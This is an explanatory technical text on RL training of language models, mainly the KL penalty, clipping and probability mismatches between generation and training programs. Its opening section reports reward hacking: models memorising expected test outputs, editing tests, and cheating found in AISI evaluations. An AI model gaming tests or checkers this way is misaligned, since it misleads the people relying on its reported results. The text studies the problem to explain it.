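When a program checks answers to mathematics or coding problems, there is no reward model to exploit, so a wrong answer can't earn more by being longer or more confident. But the program penalizes only the flaws it tests for. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, lost no reward for mixing languages in its reasoning.

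A checker can also accept bad answers. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess earns full reward a quarter of the time. Code usually earns reward by passing a fixed set of tests, and a program that stores the expected outputs will pass them. If the model can edit files, it may be able to change the tests.

Such shortcuts matter most on hard problems. Suppose a model actually solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts but earns the reward through a shortcut once in 100. About ten of every eleven rewarded answers then use the shortcut, so training mostly teaches the shortcut. Better exploration, a better baseline or a more accurate gradient would only make the model learn the shortcut faster.

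The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating by current models in all of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). A model that cheats can appear to have completed a difficult task when it has actually exploited the task or its environment. AISI observed this during evaluations rather than training, so its results don't establish how much of the cheating came from training on checkable rewards.

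## The KL penalty toward the starting model

Better labels and stricter checkers make a reward harder to exploit, but some errors always remain, so researchers also limit how far training can move the policy. They usually do this with a KL penalty, which lowers a text's reward if the policy is more likely to write it than a frozen reference model is. The reference model is normally the one that reinforcement learning started from.

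Natasha Jaques and colleagues first used the penalty for music. In *Sequence Tutor* (2017), they fine-tuned a melody-writing network with rewards based on music theory, while penalizing divergence from the original network. They applied the method to dialogue in 2019. The same year, Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty with PPO and a reward model to fine-tune GPT-2, and the penalty became standard in the three-stage recipe.

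### The modified reward and its best policy

With r as the original reward and π_ref as the reference model, the policy trains on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

The average of the logarithm over texts the policy generates is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. For a single text the logarithm can be negative, and the penalty then becomes a small bonus. The log-probability of a text is a sum over its tokens, so programs can subtract the penalty token by token. If a token has probability 0.6 under the policy and 0.3 under the reference model, its penalty is β log 2, or about 0.69β.

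We can work out exactly which policy maximizes this reward. For one prompt, the expected modified reward is

J = Σ_y π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) ]

Since r(y) = β log e^(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J = −β Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) ) )

The products π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z, gives a proper probability distribution:

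π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes

J = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Z doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore π*, the reference model with each text's probability multiplied by e^(r/β).

Suppose a piece of gibberish has a reference probability of 10⁻¹² and, because of a flaw in the reward model, a reward of 5. A good text has a reference probability of 10⁻³ and a reward of 2. The gibberish starts out a billion times less likely, but its 3-point advantage in reward multiplies its relative probability by e^(3/β). When β is below about 0.145, this factor exceeds 10⁹ and the gibberish becomes the more likely text. The change is abrupt, because under the best policy the good text is about 300 times as likely as the gibberish at β = 0.2, while the gibberish is about 10,700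 times as likely as the good text at β = 0.1.

A flaw in a real reward model probably affects many texts. If a million different pieces of gibberish each have a probability of 10⁻¹² and a reward of 5, their total probability is 10⁻⁶, and together they become more likely than the good text at any β below 0.43.

The right penalty coefficient β depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward doubles, β must double too to keep the same balance between reward and penalty. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward models to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the starting model's texts. They used β = 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts.

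Training may also end well before the policy reaches π*. In a test with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the reward of π* by sampling many texts from the reference model and weighting each by e^(r/β). After 2 million training texts, PPO earned clearly less than the best possible reward at the same KL divergence, but longer training closed most of the gap. In a short run, the number of updates can therefore limit the policy as much as β does.

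### Adjusting β during training

Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and had the program adjust β to reach it:

e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

β ← β (1 + 0.1 e)

If the target is 10 nats and the policy's KL divergence from the starting model is 10.5, e is 0.05 and β rises by 0.5%. At 15 nats the relative error is 0.5, but clipping reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by only 2%. At that maximum rate, β takes 35 updates to double. The targets were 10 nats for cheerful continuations of a story and 6 nats for vividly descriptive ones.

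### Fluency, reward accuracy and diversity

Splitting the logarithm shows that the penalty combines two incentives:

−β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β H(π) + β E[ log π_ref(y) ]

The first term is the policy's entropy, so it encourages variety. The second is higher for texts to which the reference model assigns high probability, which keeps the policy's writing fluent and on topic. Ziegler and colleagues treated the penalty as part of the definition of their story tasks. Labelers judged only the style of a continuation, and the penalty was meant to keep it coherent.

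The penalty also keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on, which limits over-optimization. It can't correct the reward model's errors on ordinary text.

How well the penalty preserves diversity depends on how close the rewards are. If two texts earn the same reward, π* keeps their relative probabilities from the reference model. Without the penalty, a policy that always writes one of them earns the same reward as one that writes both, and sampling noise tends to push training toward one. But when β is small, even small differences in reward change the probabilities greatly. With β = 0.02, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of the higher-scoring text's probability to the other's by e⁵, or about 148, compared with the reference model. A reward model's scores easily vary by that much between equally good texts, so a policy can lose most of its variety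 even with the penalty.

### Training without the penalty

Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write 24-token continuations of excerpts from novels, with a reward from a classifier trained to recognize positive product reviews. Without the KL penalty, the model wrote almost the same words after every excerpt, including "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated this text 99.97% likely to be positive.

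Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus made the output a little more varied. The model now shuffled words such as "instantly", "overwhelmingly" and "tightly", along with the name Liam, and the average score was about the same. This didn't help because an entropy bonus leaves out the log π_ref term in the formula above, which makes it equivalent to a KL penalty toward a reference model that gives every possible text the same probability. Nearly all possible texts are nonsense, so staying close to that reference model doesn't keep the output readable.

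A bug in the same project suggests that the KL penalty can keep text coherent even when the reward is wrong. A code change flipped the sign of the reward, so training favored the texts that people rated worst. This would normally produce incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The two flips apparently canceled out for the penalty, so it still kept the model close to natural language. Labelers were told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

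The researchers were asleep at the time and found the problem only after training had finished. They suggested giving labelers a way to stop training, like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line. The penalty had kept the text fluent, as designed, but that did not make the text good.

### InstructGPT: the best β and the pretraining loss

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues varied the penalty coefficient β and had people rate the resulting models' answers on a 1-to-7 scale. Ratings were best with β around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. The policy can exploit the reward model if the penalty is too small, and can hardly improve on its starting point if the penalty is too large.

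The penalty didn't prevent another problem, however. After reinforcement learning, the models did worse on several standard language tests, even though people preferred their answers. To fix this, Ouyang and colleagues added the ordinary language modeling loss on the kind of text used for pretraining:

J = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

Here z is a passage from the pretraining data, and γ was 27.8. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, prompted with a few worked examples. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible continuation of a passage.

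| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | PPO with pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French–English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The pretraining loss recovered most of the benchmark performance lost during PPO, with little effect on how much people liked the answers. A stronger KL penalty did not work as well. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 2, 100 times the default, and used the original GPT-3 as the reference model. Reward fell considerably, and the scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still did not fully recover.

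This is probably because the penalty compares the two models only on answers to the training prompts. The policy can stay close to the reference model on those prompts and still get worse at tasks they rarely involve. The pretraining loss covers a much broader range of text, but it doesn't replace the KL penalty, because β = 0 gave poor results even with the pretraining loss.

The extra loss also made training less sensitive to the learning rate. Without it, every run on the two smaller models with a learning rate above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged, even though PPO's standard setup already included a KL penalty. Its main drawback was that it doubled the training time. Even with the extra loss, when Ouyang and colleagues trained the smallest model for twice as long, its DROP and SQuADv2 scores fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

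### When rare errors in the reward are extreme

A policy can exploit some rewards while staying extremely close to the reference model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for rewards with heavy-tailed errors, meaning very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution.

Let q be the probability that the reference model writes a text with a reward above some high value t. Suppose a policy behaves like the reference model, except that a small fraction ε of the time it writes one of these high-reward texts. Its average reward rises by roughly εt, and its KL divergence from the reference model is at most ε log(1/q).

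If rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, q is roughly e^(−t²/2), so the divergence can be about εt²/2. The average reward then rises by about 2/t per nat of divergence, and this gain shrinks as the texts become more extreme. With a heavy tail such as q = 1/t², the divergence is at most 2ε log t, and the gain per nat is at least t / (2 log t), which grows without limit as t increases. For t = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.001, the average reward rises by about 1,000 while the KL divergence is less than 0.03 nats.

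No positive β prevents this. The sum Z in the formula for π* is infinite, so for any policy there is another with a higher modified reward. If the extreme scores come from errors unrelated to quality, the texts that receive them are no better than average, so the policy can earn an enormous reward without improving.

Real reward models probably don't have this problem. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of several and found them consistent with light-tailed errors, for which their theory predicts the penalty works. A reward of 0 or 1 can't have a heavy tail. The problem is a risk for rewards with no upper limit, but it doesn't explain the failures researchers had already seen.

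### Estimating the divergence from samples

The exact KL divergence is a sum over every possible text, so programs have to estimate it from the texts the policy writes. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compares two common estimators. With u = π_ref(a | s) / π(a | s) for a sampled token a, they are

K1 = −log u

K3 = u − 1 − log u

Both estimators give the correct KL divergence on average, because the average of u over the policy's samples is 1. K3 is never negative and usually has lower variance, so many programs use it.

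An estimator with the right average can still give the wrong gradient. The average estimate depends on the policy in two ways, because the policy determines both which tokens come up and what the estimate is for each one. For a single token, the gradient of the average of an estimator k is

∇E[k] = E[ ∇k ] + E[ k ∇ log π ]

A program that subtracts k from the reward includes only the second term, because it treats rewards as fixed numbers. If the program adds k to the loss instead, as GRPO does, differentiation gives only the first term. For K1, the first term averages zero, so K1 gives the correct gradient when it is in the reward and has no effect on average when it is in the loss. For K3, neither term alone gives the correct gradient.

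In this example, the policy chooses token A with probability 0.9 and token B with probability 0.1, while the reference model gives each 0.5. The table shows the gradient of the penalty with respect to the log-odds of A. A positive number means training moves the policy back toward the reference model.

| Estimator and position | Average estimate | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Exact KL divergence | 0.368 | 0.198 |
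| K1 in the reward | 0.368 | 0.198 |
| K1 in the loss | 0.368 | 0 |
| K3 in the reward | 0.368 | −0.202 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.368 | 0.400 |

Using K3 in the reward pushes the policy away from the reference model. B is five times less likely under the policy than under the reference model, so K3 is 2.39 for B but only 0.14 for A. Subtracting K3 from the reward therefore makes B even less likely. Using K3 in the loss pulls the policy back toward the reference model, but the gradient is that of the reverse divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), calculated token by token.

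*A Comedy of Estimators* tested all four combinations by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, with β from 0.05 to 1. K3 in the reward caused partial or complete collapse at every β. K1 in the loss should have had no effect, but it added noise, and training became unstable at the two highest values of β with Qwen and at all but one value with Llama. With four updates per batch instead of one, every Qwen run with K1 in the loss collapsed.

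The other two combinations were stable, and K1 in the reward gave better results than K3 in the loss. With β = 0.05, the relative gains over K3 in the loss were 6% for Qwen and 16% for Llama on mathematics, and 19% for Qwen and 4% for Llama on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions. Using either estimator in both the reward and the loss restores the missing term, and in another test with Qwen this also gave better results than K3 in the loss alone.

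These results support using the correct gradient, but comparing the two methods at the same β isn't entirely fair. Suppose A is the right answer with a reward of 1, B is wrong and earns 0, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. With β = 0.05 and K1 in the reward, the best policy favors A by e²⁰, or about 485 million to 1. With K3 in the loss, training comes to rest where the two gradients balance:

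p(1 − p) = β(p − 0.5)

Solving for p gives 0.976, or odds of 40 to 1. If a solution needs ten such choices, the policy gets all of them right only 78% of the time. K3 in the loss can therefore restrict the policy much more tightly at the same β, which may explain some of its lower scores.

### Dropping the penalty with checkable rewards

Many 2025 training recipes for mathematics and code had no KL penalty. DAPO left it out, as did the large-scale training systems AReaL and LlamaRL. A checkable reward removes one of the main reasons for the penalty, because there is no reward model that becomes unreliable on unfamiliar text. A model that learns to reason at length may also need to write very differently from its starting model. Dropping the penalty also saves the computation needed to run a frozen reference model on every answer.

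In theory, a small penalty shouldn't limit accuracy much. With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, π* multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^(1/β). If the reference model is right 1% of the time, π* is right 2.7% of the time at β = 1, 22% at β = 0.3, and 99.6% at β = 0.1.

However, training moves the policy further from the reference model than necessary, because it also changes wording and formatting in ways unrelated to correctness. These changes add up over a long answer. If the policy drifts by an average of 0.02 nats per token, the total over a 1,000-token answer is 20 nats. At β = 0.05, the penalty is then 1, which equals the reward for a correct answer.

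*A Comedy of Estimators* reports that when the model generated new answers for every update, accuracy on both mathematics and science questions fell steadily as the penalty's weight, β, rose from 0.05 to 1. The penalty apparently wasn't necessary to keep these runs stable over their 250 steps.

### Training on out-of-date answers

Large training systems often generate answers while the model is being updated, so some answers come from an older version of the policy. This policy lag can make training unstable. In another experiment in *A Comedy of Estimators*, answers could be up to ten updates old. Runs on mathematics and on CountDown became unstable without a KL penalty. A penalty with β = 0.005 kept them stable for up to 350 steps, whether it used K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss.

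Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, left the penalty out because they found that it "constrains learning ability". When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics using answers generated ten updates earlier, the run collapsed without further measures. They traced the collapse to the importance weights that correct for out-of-date data. A few answers got very large weights and dominated the updates. Their method lowers the learning rate when this happens and uses a baseline designed for weighted samples. It remained stable with answers up to 128 updates old.

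The two papers agree more than they seem to, since both found that training at this lag was unstable without some remedy, and each found one. Neither shows that the penalty is the only way to handle old data, or that it is always too restrictive.

### Ring-Zero and the moving reference model

The clearest evidence for the penalty comes from Tang and colleagues, who trained the Ring-Zero models directly from base models. When they removed the penalty in a test on the 104-billion-parameter model, the reward crashed, entropy collapsed, and the difference between the probabilities computed by the generating program and the training program kept growing. With the penalty, the reward rose steadily and entropy did not collapse.

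The KL coefficient was only 0.0001, but the training method was unusually aggressive. It gave rare tokens more influence than standard clipping does, and each batch was large enough for 8 to 16 updates. Tang and colleagues found that methods that strengthened rare tokens learned faster but were less stable. They didn't repeat the no-penalty test on the trillion-parameter model.

They also replaced the reference model with the latest version of the policy every 400 steps. This weakens the penalty over time. If the policy reached its optimum before each replacement, every stage would multiply each text's probability by another factor of e^(r/β). After k stages, the result would be

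π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) e^(k r(y)/β)

which is the best policy for a fixed reference model and a coefficient of β/k. A moving reference model therefore limits how quickly the policy changes but not how far it can eventually go. *A Comedy of Estimators* also notes that regularly resetting the reference model can close the performance gap between training with and without a penalty.

Training remained stable when Tang and colleagues removed the penalty in the second stage, after restarting from a base model fine-tuned on the first policy's shortened answers. But they changed the loss at the same time, so that each answer counted equally regardless of length, and the restart had reduced the mismatch between the two programs. The penalty may have been unnecessary by then, but this doesn't mean they could have left it out from the beginning.

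### Collapse despite a penalty

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, found a case where the penalty didn't prevent collapse. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on CountDown with GRPO, using each batch for only one update. PPO-style clipping has no effect here, because the current policy always generated the answers itself. Training collapsed within 800 steps without a penalty, and the reward still crashed to zero around step 900 with a penalty of β = 0.001.

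A difference this small between individual runs could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that the penalty delayed the collapse. The coefficient may also have been too low, since 0.001 was the only value they tried in this setting. In another experiment, they used two updates per batch and a simpler method with neither clipping nor importance weights. This method collapsed within 120 to 180 steps in both runs, but a sufficiently strong KL penalty stabilized it.

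Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalty limits the average distance from the reference model but not the damage from individual updates. They proved that if an update changes a token's probability p by a small amount δ, the policy moves by at least about

δ² / ( 2p(1 − p) )

in KL divergence. The same change of 0.005 therefore moves the policy about 25 times as far at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.5. Their own method skips answers that the policy already considers very likely, and it stayed stable where GRPO with a penalty had collapsed. Skipping the same share of answers at random led to collapse within 100 steps, so the benefit didn't come just from training on fewer answers.

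### Comparing the tests

| Test | Policy size | β | Age of the data | Run length | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Comedy of Estimators*, new answers | 7B and 8B | 0.05–1 | New for every update | 250 steps | Higher β lowered accuracy |
| *A Comedy of Estimators*, old answers | 4B and 7B | 0.005 | Up to 10 updates old | Up to 350 steps | Stable only with the penalty |
| Tang and colleagues | 104B | 0.0001 | 8–16 updates per batch | – | Reward crashed without the penalty |
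| Zhang and colleagues, GRPO | 3B | 0.001 | New for every update | About 900 steps | Collapsed even with the penalty |
| Zhang and colleagues, no clipping | 3B | "Sufficiently strong" | 2 updates per batch | Collapse at 120–180 steps without the penalty | Stable with the penalty |

The size of β doesn't explain the pattern. The weakest penalty in the table prevented a crash, while one ten times as strong did not. The coefficients also aren't directly comparable, because their effect depends on the estimator, where the program applies the penalty, and the scale of the rewards. For example, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so the same β is a third as strong relative to the reward when σ is 0.33.

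Policy lag better explains when the penalty helped. Two of the three successes were in runs that trained on old answers or made many updates per batch, where small errors can compound. The third used a method without clipping, so only the penalty limited the size of the changes. In runs with new answers and a moderate learning rate, the penalty mostly lowered accuracy or failed to prevent collapse.

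Even that conclusion is less certain because the experiments with new answers, in which the penalty only lowered accuracy, stopped after 250 steps. Zhang and colleagues' GRPO runs improved at first and collapsed much later, so a short experiment could measure the loss of accuracy but miss a collapse that the penalty might prevent.

The case for a penalty is strong when the reward is learned, because both Ziegler and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues got poor text without one. When the reward is checkable, a penalty is one of several ways to keep training stable. A small coefficient and a regularly updated reference model make the most sense for long runs on old data. In tests so far, coefficients of 0.05 or more clearly reduced accuracy and gave no benefit that a smaller one couldn't provide.

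## Update size, sampling mismatch and implementation details

Even with a KL penalty and the right reward and objective, training can collapse because a single update is too large or the program computes updates from slightly wrong probabilities.

### What clipping does to rare and common tokens

PPO measures a change by the importance ratio, a token's current probability divided by its old one. Suppose updates raise one token from 0.01 to 0.03 and another from 0.90 to 0.95. With clipping at 0.2, the weight on each token's gradient depends on the sign of its advantage:

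| Change | Ratio | Weight if the advantage is positive | Weight if the advantage is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.03 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.90 to 0.95 | 1.056 | 1.056 | 1.056 |

If the rare token has a positive advantage, clipping removed its own gradient once its probability passed 0.012. The probability reached 0.03 only because a step overshot or because updates for other tokens also raised it. If the advantage is negative, the objective pushes the probability down at three times the normal strength. Clipping doesn't affect the common token's update.

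PPO stops the rare token's change but allows the common token's, even though the common token's change moves the policy further. If the other tokens keep their relative probabilities, the KL divergence of the old distribution from the new one is 0.009 nats for the rare token's change and 0.021 nats for the common token's.

One alternative caps the ratio but uses it only as a fixed weight, so the update still raises the probability of a rare token with a ratio of 3. Lambert calls this method CISPO in *Lecture 4*, and Tang and colleagues used a version of it to strengthen rare tokens in Ring-Zero.

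In the first update on a new batch, every ratio is 1 and clipping does nothing. Clipping starts to matter when the program splits the batch into several updates or goes through it more than once. Lambert says two to six passes are typical and recommends watching the share of clipped tokens. If it exceeds 50%, the policy is changing too fast. A share of zero can result from making only one update per batch, or from a bug that compares the old probabilities with themselves.

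### Ratios over a whole text

The exact correction for a whole text is a weight equal to the product of its token ratios. Over all texts the old policy might write, the average weight is exactly 1. If the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, most ratios are between 0.9 and 1.1. But for long texts, nearly all weights are then close to zero, and a few enormous ones bring the average up to 1.

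The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted texts would be as informative as a batch with weights w:

(Σ w)² / Σ w²

If 63 texts have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the batch of 64 is worth only 2.6 texts. With the token ratios above, the results for a very large batch are:

| Length in tokens | Median weight | Effective share of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.94 | 89% |
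| 1,000 | 0.29 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.000004 | Almost 0 |

PPO and GRPO avoid the product by weighting each token by its own ratio. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that a token ratio corrects the choice of the next token but not the probability of the text before it. Using token ratios therefore introduces some bias but makes the updates much less noisy.

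Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, proposed a method called GSPO that uses one ratio for the whole answer. For an answer of L tokens, it is

s = ( π(y | x) / π_old(y | x) )^(1/L)

GSPO clips the geometric mean of an answer's token ratios, so clipping keeps or drops the entire answer instead of individual tokens. This limits the average change per token, but the total probability of a long answer can still change a lot. The clipping limits were 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above it, and the upper limit allows the probability of a 1,000-token answer to rise by a factor of about 1.5 and that of a 10,000-token answer by a factor of about 55.

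The theoretical argument for GSPO is weaker than its results. Zheng and colleagues object that each token ratio relies on a single sample from its next-token distribution. But an importance weight is correct on average even with one sample, and a batch averages over many contexts. GSPO's own ratio is also not an exact importance weight, because GSPO raises it to the power 1/L. In practice, GSPO gives all tokens in an answer the same weight, very close to 1, whereas GRPO's weights have no upper limit for tokens with negative advantages.

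The tests used a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. With the same compute, GSPO scored higher than GRPO on AIME 2024 and two programming benchmarks, even though it clipped a share of tokens about 100 times as large. Zheng and colleagues report that once a GRPO run had collapsed, returning to an earlier checkpoint and tuning the settings often didn't fix it.

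In earlier experiments, training on the roughly 20% of tokens with the highest entropy improved exploration and stability. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) therefore argues against weighting all tokens equally, and its method computes a separate ratio for each group of tokens with similar entropy.

### Stopping and scoring

Small choices in the code caused trouble long before models wrote answers thousands of tokens long. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced the summarization work of Stiennon and colleagues and listed more than 20 such choices. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with four random seeds per size. GPT-3.5 preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human ones nearly 80% of the time.

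Several of the details concern the end-of-text token. The reward model learns to score a summary only at this token, and its outputs elsewhere are almost always negative. In one example, the output was 0.65 at the end-of-text token and −3.9 three tokens earlier. A program that reads the output at the wrong position therefore trains the policy on a meaningless number, and the error can go unnoticed because the program doesn't crash.

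A summary with no end-of-text token has no valid score. Huang and colleagues had the policy write 53 tokens, cut the text at the first end-of-text token, and gave a fixed reward of −1 if there was none. This penalty also discourages long summaries, but only if finished ones usually score above −1. The largest reward model scored two finished summaries from the smallest supervised model at −3.4 and −4.0, so the penalty could favor unfinished text early in training.

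Supervised fine-tuning also has to teach the policy to stop writing. Training programs pad short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length, and they leave the padding tokens out of the loss. Many use the end-of-text token as padding. The loss then skips the real end-of-text token too, and the trained model often keeps writing past the point where it should stop.

Reward normalization had less consistent effects. Huang and colleagues followed Stiennon and colleagues in shifting the rewards so that human-written summaries averaged zero, and also tested dividing the rewards in each batch by their standard deviation. GPT-3.5 preferred the summaries produced with this division less often, mostly because they were shorter. At equal length, they were about as good as those produced without this step.

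*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) tested similar choices on a 7-billion-parameter chat model. With basic PPO, the training loss settled and the reward rose, but people and GPT-4 didn't rate the answers as better. More useful warning signs than loss or reward were a growing KL divergence, longer answers, and falling perplexity under the policy itself as the model became more certain of a few patterns.

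Dividing the rewards by a running standard deviation didn't help. Also subtracting the mean and clipping the result to a fixed range stabilized training, at least for a while. Even with a narrow range of ±0.3, the warning signs still rose slowly, which suggests that clipping delayed the problem. Wider ranges eventually gave higher rewards, but not necessarily better answers. Only a penalty on KL divergence or entropy kept long runs stable.

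### Learning rate, batch size and optimizer

Learning rates for PPO on language models are very low. The table shows the settings in the two reproductions and the ranges Lambert describes as common.

| Source | Policy learning rate | Batch |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues (2024) | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 512 summaries |
| *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 128 answers, in updates of 32 |
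| Lambert | 1 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 256 to 1,024 prompts |

Huang and colleagues used the same learning rate for supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling and PPO at every model size, without searching for the best value. OpenAI had searched separately for each stage. The reproduction still worked, so the exact value can't be critical within this range. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* set the critic's learning rate to about three times the policy's, and *OpenRLHF* (2024), the paper on a widely used training library, also recommends a higher rate for the critic.

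Even so, two of the four runs with the smallest model went wrong, although the four differed only in random seed. The two runs reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats. They earned higher reward than the others, but GPT-3.5 chose their summaries over human ones less than 20% of the time. Their policies had started running words together without spaces, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedme".

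Larger batches reduce gradient noise. Lambert considers increasing the batch size one of the easiest ways to stabilize training, and more effective than most tuning of other settings. It isn't equivalent to changing the learning rate, though, because it also affects how often clipping occurs.

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) used PyTorch to reproduce the 2019 work of Ziegler and colleagues, whose code used TensorFlow. Surprisingly, the two libraries implement the Adam optimizer differently. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by a measure of the gradient's recent size plus a small constant, ε. PyTorch in effect multiplies ε by √(1 − β₂ᵗ) at step t, where β₂ is usually 0.999. This makes the constant about 32 times smaller than in TensorFlow at the first step, and the difference fades over a few thousand steps.

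A smaller constant allows larger steps for parameters with tiny gradients. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and a gradient of 10⁻⁵, the first step is 50% of the learning rate in PyTorch and 3% in TensorFlow. To measure the effect on PPO, the Hugging Face team trained on the same recorded texts and rewards with both versions:

| After two rounds of training | TensorFlow's Adam | PyTorch's Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 |
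| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Share of tokens clipped | 0.46% | 2.02% |
| Approximate KL divergence | 0.0004 | 0.0024 |

Rewriting PyTorch's Adam to follow TensorFlow's formula brought all four numbers close to the original ones. The choice of optimizer had little effect on the smallest GPT-2's final performance. With the largest GPT-2, PyTorch's version caused spikes in KL divergence, up to 17.5 nats in one run.

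### Problems that came with scale

The problems with scoring, stopping and large updates existed before 2022, in models with at most a few billion parameters and summaries of about 50 tokens. Slightly out-of-date data was also common, because PPO reuses each batch, but it did little harm with such short texts. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* tested an extreme case by using the starting model as the old policy in PPO's ratio for the whole run. Training began to fluctuate only in its later stages.

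Answers later grew to thousands of tokens, and many of the largest models were mixtures of experts. Training systems also began using separate programs to generate text and compute gradients, and later ran those programs at the same time. These changes made small errors in token probabilities much more harmful.

### When two programs give different probabilities

Generation programs such as vLLM and SGLang add numbers in a different order from training programs such as FSDP and Megatron, and because of rounding, the order can change the result. In bfloat16, the 16-bit format most training uses, 256 + 1 rounds to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, but adding the two 1s first gives 258. These differences accumulate over a model's layers.

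*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the generation and training programs agreed closely on most tokens. In some batches, however, the largest difference in log-probability was close to 1, meaning that one program gave a token about 2.7 times the probability the other did. In one case, the generation program produced "that" after "The problem states", where the training program's most likely token was a colon followed by a blank line.

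To test whether such differences could cause a collapse, the researchers built VeXact, a generation program whose probabilities exactly match the training program's. It uses the same model code and a fixed order of operations, which makes it somewhat slower. They trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model with REINFORCE, making one update per batch. With vLLM, the reward rose until about step 280 and then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, while accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 29% to 7%. With VeXact, the reward reached 0.753 and accuracy reached 53%. Nothing else differed between the runs, so this is strong evidence that the mismatch caused the collapse.

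GRPO runs on a 1.7-billion-parameter model also failed with vLLM. With several updates per batch, the program needs an old probability for each token, and it can get it in two ways:

- The training program can recompute it. The ratios then start at exactly 1, so PPO's clipping can't detect the mismatch. The reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 in the first 650 steps and later collapsed to near zero.
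- The generation program can supply the probability it used when sampling. The ratio then includes the mismatch, but the gradient still improves the training program's probabilities, not those of the program that writes the answers. The reward fell to about 0.4.

With VeXact, it stayed around 0.93. In a separate test of the second option, 17.3% of token log-probabilities moved in the wrong direction after updates, compared with none for VeXact. The usual KL estimates gave no early warning in the first run, staying nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

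### Correcting or removing the mismatch

The obvious correction is to multiply each token's gradient by k = p / q, where p is its probability in the training program and q its probability in the generation program. Yu and colleagues show why this can be unstable. If d is the difference between the two programs' log-odds for the token, then

k = p + (1 − p) eᵈ

With d = 1, the weight is 2.5 for a token with p = 0.1 but only 1.02 for one with p = 0.99. In dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, d stays close to zero. In mixtures of experts, a tiny difference can send a token to different experts, which occasionally makes d very large. Yu and colleagues calculated that, for a trained mixture-of-experts model, exact correction raised the bound on gradient variance more than twentyfold over no correction.

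A common remedy, truncated importance sampling, puts a fixed cap on k, the trainer's probability for a token, p, divided by the sampler's. A cap of 2 takes effect when d, the difference in log-odds between the two, exceeds 0.75 for a token with p = 0.1, but only above 4.6 for a token with p = 0.99. The cap therefore biases mostly the uncertain tokens. Yu and colleagues found that the size of d hardly depends on the token's probability, so they set the cap to 1 + λ(1 − p), which takes effect at the same d for every token. This gave the highest average over five mathematics tests on all three mixture-of-experts models they tried.

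For very likely tokens, the correction's cap is so close to 1 that rounding errors in the stored log-probabilities can trigger it. Yu and colleagues raised average accuracy from 29.0% to 34.8% by setting a minimum of 0.005 for 1 − p.

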